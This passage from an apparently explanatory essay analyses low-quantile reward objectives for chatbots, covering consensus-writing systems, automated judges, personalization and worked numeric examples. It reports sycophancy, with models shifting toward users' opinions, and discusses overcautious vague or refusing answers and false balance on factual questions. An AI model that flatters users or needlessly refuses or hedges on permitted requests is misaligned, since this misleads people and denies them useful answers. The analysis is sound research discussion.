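The researchers also left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group, and those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. This is good evidence that the statements weren't completely bland, because leaving someone out would have made no difference if they had been vague enough for anyone to accept.

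A statement can leave out a minority's proposal. In one randomly chosen example, two of three people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted to lower them because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement, and proposed teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It included two of the third person's reasons but not the proposal to lower the limits.

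Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the idea into a system called the Habermas Machine. Its reward model predicts how each group member would rank the candidate statements, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so it doesn't score candidates by the low end of predicted judgments. In each of 75 groups of six, one person was paid to act as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time.

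A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and its advantage in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

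These results suggest that a system can aim for broad approval and still write informative text. They don't settle the question for low quantiles, which give much more weight to the least satisfied people than a voting rule does. The participants also wrote down their opinions first, which gave the model specific points to include. A chatbot answering a stranger has no written opinions to draw on and may have to guess what critics would object to.

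### Automated judges and divisive prompts

Developers often measure quality with an automated judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. These judges favor one answer even on questions that divide people, which makes it hard to measure how much quality is lost to caution. On MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed about, the judge in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner 74 percent of the time, about as often as on pairs that raters agreed about.

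When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent, and the rest were ties. Between two refusals, it strongly preferred the one that recommended professional help or proposed a solution. Refusals that plainly stated the chatbot couldn't comply won 22 percent of the time and lost 71 percent.

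The researchers found the same bias in the WildBench requests they had picked as the most divisive. In all 21 disputes over whether to comply or refuse, the benchmark's judge preferred the answer that complied. On six unclear requests, one of the models asked the user what they meant, and that answer lost five times. In a separate test on unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification.

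So a cautious policy that refused or asked questions more often would probably lose points on such benchmarks, even if as many people welcomed the change as disliked it. A developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether the policy's answers had become worse. The paper recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the benchmarks fairer, but it would also remove the prompts on which scoring by low quantiles makes the most difference. To find out whether cautious answers are bland, a developer would need to have people rate them, with separate questions about usefulness and harm.

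### The case for making disagreement visible

Another criticism is that the goal itself is wrong, because a chatbot should sometimes say things that its readers dispute. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that disagreement should stay visible in a conversation. Their main concern is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. Human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and a reward model learns that preference.

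They propose three habits for a chatbot. It should mark the limits of any view it gives, point out when a user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason such as new evidence, not because the user insists. They built a score for the last habit and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with samples of 198 and 100 respectively. On contested questions, both models tended to move towards the user's opinion and gave poor reasons for changing position. The authors describe this test as a small illustration. The score also depends on a rubric for what counts as a good reason, which they accept people could dispute.

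Their argument points to two problems with low-end scoring. A score computed one answer at a time can't show whether a chatbot changed its mind for a good reason, because that depends on what it said before. A low quantile also rewards smoothing over conflict whenever the smoother answer offends fewer people.

A low quantile could also reduce flattery. Suppose a user mentions a political opinion, and a flattering reply gets a 9 from raters who share it and a 2 from the rest. A balanced reply that gets a 6 from everyone would have the higher 10 percent quantile, and also the higher mean if fewer than 57 percent of raters shared the opinion. This only works if raters judge the reply from their own point of view. If they imagine themselves as the user, they may all reward the flattery, and there would be no predicted disagreement to penalize.

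### Applying caution only to harm

The most direct remedy is the one suggested earlier, which is to collect separate safety ratings and use the low end of those only. A developer could train the policy on

reward = mean overall rating − w · max(floor − 10% quantile of safety ratings, 0)

Suppose the floor is 5 and w is 2. If 3 percent of raters give the full answer to the political request a 1 for safety and the rest give it a 9, its safety quantile is 9, so there is no penalty and it keeps its score of 7.8. Suppose another answer has the same overall ratings, but 12 percent of raters think it is dangerous and give it a 1 for safety. Its safety quantile is 1 and its penalty is 8, so its score falls to −0.2, below the vague answer's 4.

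This removes most of the pressure towards bland style, since people who dislike an answer's length or tone now lower its score only through their share of the mean. It requires an extra question for every answer. People who disapprove of an answer may also report their disapproval as harm, especially if they know how the developer will use the ratings. The rule still misses a danger that only 3 percent of raters notice, such as a wrong dose.

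### Using it as a limit or a tie-breaker

A developer can also score answers by a weighted average of the mean and the 10 percent quantile, with more weight on the mean. The full answer beats the vague one until the quantile has more than 56 percent of the weight.

A limit is less predictable, because a stricter one can produce a bolder choice. Suppose the developer discards every answer whose 10 percent quantile is below 2 and returns the remaining answer with the highest mean. The full answer is discarded, and the vague answer beats the refusal. If the limit is 5, no answer passes. A rule that then falls back on all the answers, as DARC's cap does, would return the full answer.

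A tie-breaker avoids this problem. The developer keeps the answers whose predicted mean is within some margin of the best and returns the one with the highest low-end score, so the predicted mean can never fall by more than the margin. In the example, a margin of 0.5 leaves only the full answer. DARC's ε rule instead measures closeness by the entropic value. With its default β of 1, that value is 2.9 for the full answer and 4 for the vague one, so all three of DARC's rules would return the vague answer here.

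Limiting how much the average rating can fall also limits the protection for critics. If every good answer divides people, using the low quantile only as a tie-breaker leaves critics as unhappy as optimizing the mean does. The tie-breaker helps only when the policy can write an alternative that is almost as good on average and much less upsetting to them.

### Changing α with the stakes

People might accept a rare bad poem more readily than a rare bad answer about medication, so a developer might use a small α for medical questions and the ordinary mean for poetry. A distributional reward model predicts the whole range of human judgments, so a developer who uses it to choose among sampled answers can change α without any training. A trained policy would need a separate version for each level, or a control like the one Liu and colleagues built for a model's own worst answers.

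Someone then has to sort requests by their stakes, and a mistake could lead to the wrong level of caution. A deeper problem is that the stakes are often high for the person who doesn't get an answer. A vague reply to someone who wants to know whether their symptoms mean a stroke could be more dangerous than a blunt one that some readers find alarming. High stakes are a good reason to look closely at the low end of safety ratings, but they don't justify optimizing a low quantile of overall ratings, because those ratings may be low for reasons unrelated to danger.

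A small change in α can also change which answer is chosen. In the first example, the vague answer has the higher quantile when α is 15 percent, and the full answer does when α is 16 percent. Since α also sets how large a group must be to block an answer, a developer who adjusts it by subject also changes which groups can do so.

### Giving people different answers

If the 15 percent who hate the full answer are among the 20 percent who like the refusal, the policy could give the refusal to them and the full answer to everyone else. The mean would rise to 8.85, and nobody would get the vague answer. In their work on consensus statements, Bakker and colleagues predicted individual ratings without sorting people into demographic groups, using only a paragraph of each person's opinion to tell people apart. But most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't written such a paragraph. Zou and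 colleagues leave caution that varies by user or group to future work.

Vishwarupe and colleagues object that a chatbot which adapts to each person's stated views gives them nothing to argue with. Its answers look diverse across all users, but each user hears their own opinion. Personalizing tone, length and technical level avoids most of this objection. It would also remove many disagreements among raters, since *Diverging Preferences* traced most of them to style or unclear requests. Personalizing the content of contested answers is riskier, and it does not protect people outside the conversation whom an answer might harm.

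### Presenting several views

An answer can describe a dispute instead of avoiding it. In the political example, the policy could write the argument that the user asked for and add the strongest replies. Suppose 85 percent of raters give this answer an 8 and the critics give it a 5. Its mean is 7.55, only 0.25 below the full answer's, and its 10 percent quantile is 5, above the vague answer's 4. If the policy had better answers like this one to choose from, low-end scoring would choose a specific answer without any change to the rule, and so would the tie-breaker with a margin of 0.5.

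The critics' reasons can help to produce such answers because, unlike a rating of 1, they show what was wrong. In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, group members critiqued the winning statement and the machine revised it. People preferred the revised version between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put work into it, so the researchers ran a control with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but only one version of the machine received them. Groups ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. Tessler and colleagues also report that the revised statements incorporated criticism from the minority, although support for the majority's position increased after the discussions.

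*Generative Social Choice* (2025) keeps different views separate with a method called PROSE, which builds a slate of statements, each written for one group of people. The researchers instruct the language model to write a strong opinion with a single clear stance and not to list several viewpoints. They still needed a minimum length to keep empty statements off the slate, and dropped it only at the lowest level of approval.

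Covering several views makes answers longer, and length is the most common cause of disagreement among raters, so the extra text may itself displease some of them. It can also make a weak position seem better supported than it is. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that presents two sides might offend fewer people than a plain no, and optimizing for a low quantile could favour it for that reason. A developer would need to exclude questions of fact from this objective or ask raters to judge accuracy separately.

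### Who sets α?

At present, developers choose how cautious to make the model. Zou and colleagues recommend choosing β, τ and ε on a held-out set of prompts, to balance average quality against disagreement. But data alone can't settle this choice, because the measure used for tuning already reflects an attitude to risk. One of their main measures is the mean minus 1.99 standard deviations. By that measure, the full answer in the first example scores 2.1 and the vague answer scores 4, so tuning the settings to raise it would favor the vague answer.

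A developer could also ask people how much risk they would accept, for example whether they would prefer an answer they would certainly rate 4 or one with an 85 percent chance of a 9 and a 15 percent chance of a 1. A person whose choices follow the entropic value takes the certain 4 only if their β is above 0.62. If most people take the gamble, a rule that picks the vague answer is more cautious than the people it is meant to serve.

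The question assumes that nobody knows in advance whether they will be among the critics. People who are in the minority on every topic know that they will be, so for them it isn't a gamble. Their answers, and those of people whom a chatbot's advice might harm, would have to count separately. Letting each user set α for their own conversations would avoid the need for a common level on matters of taste, but it would give no say to the people whom the advice might harm.
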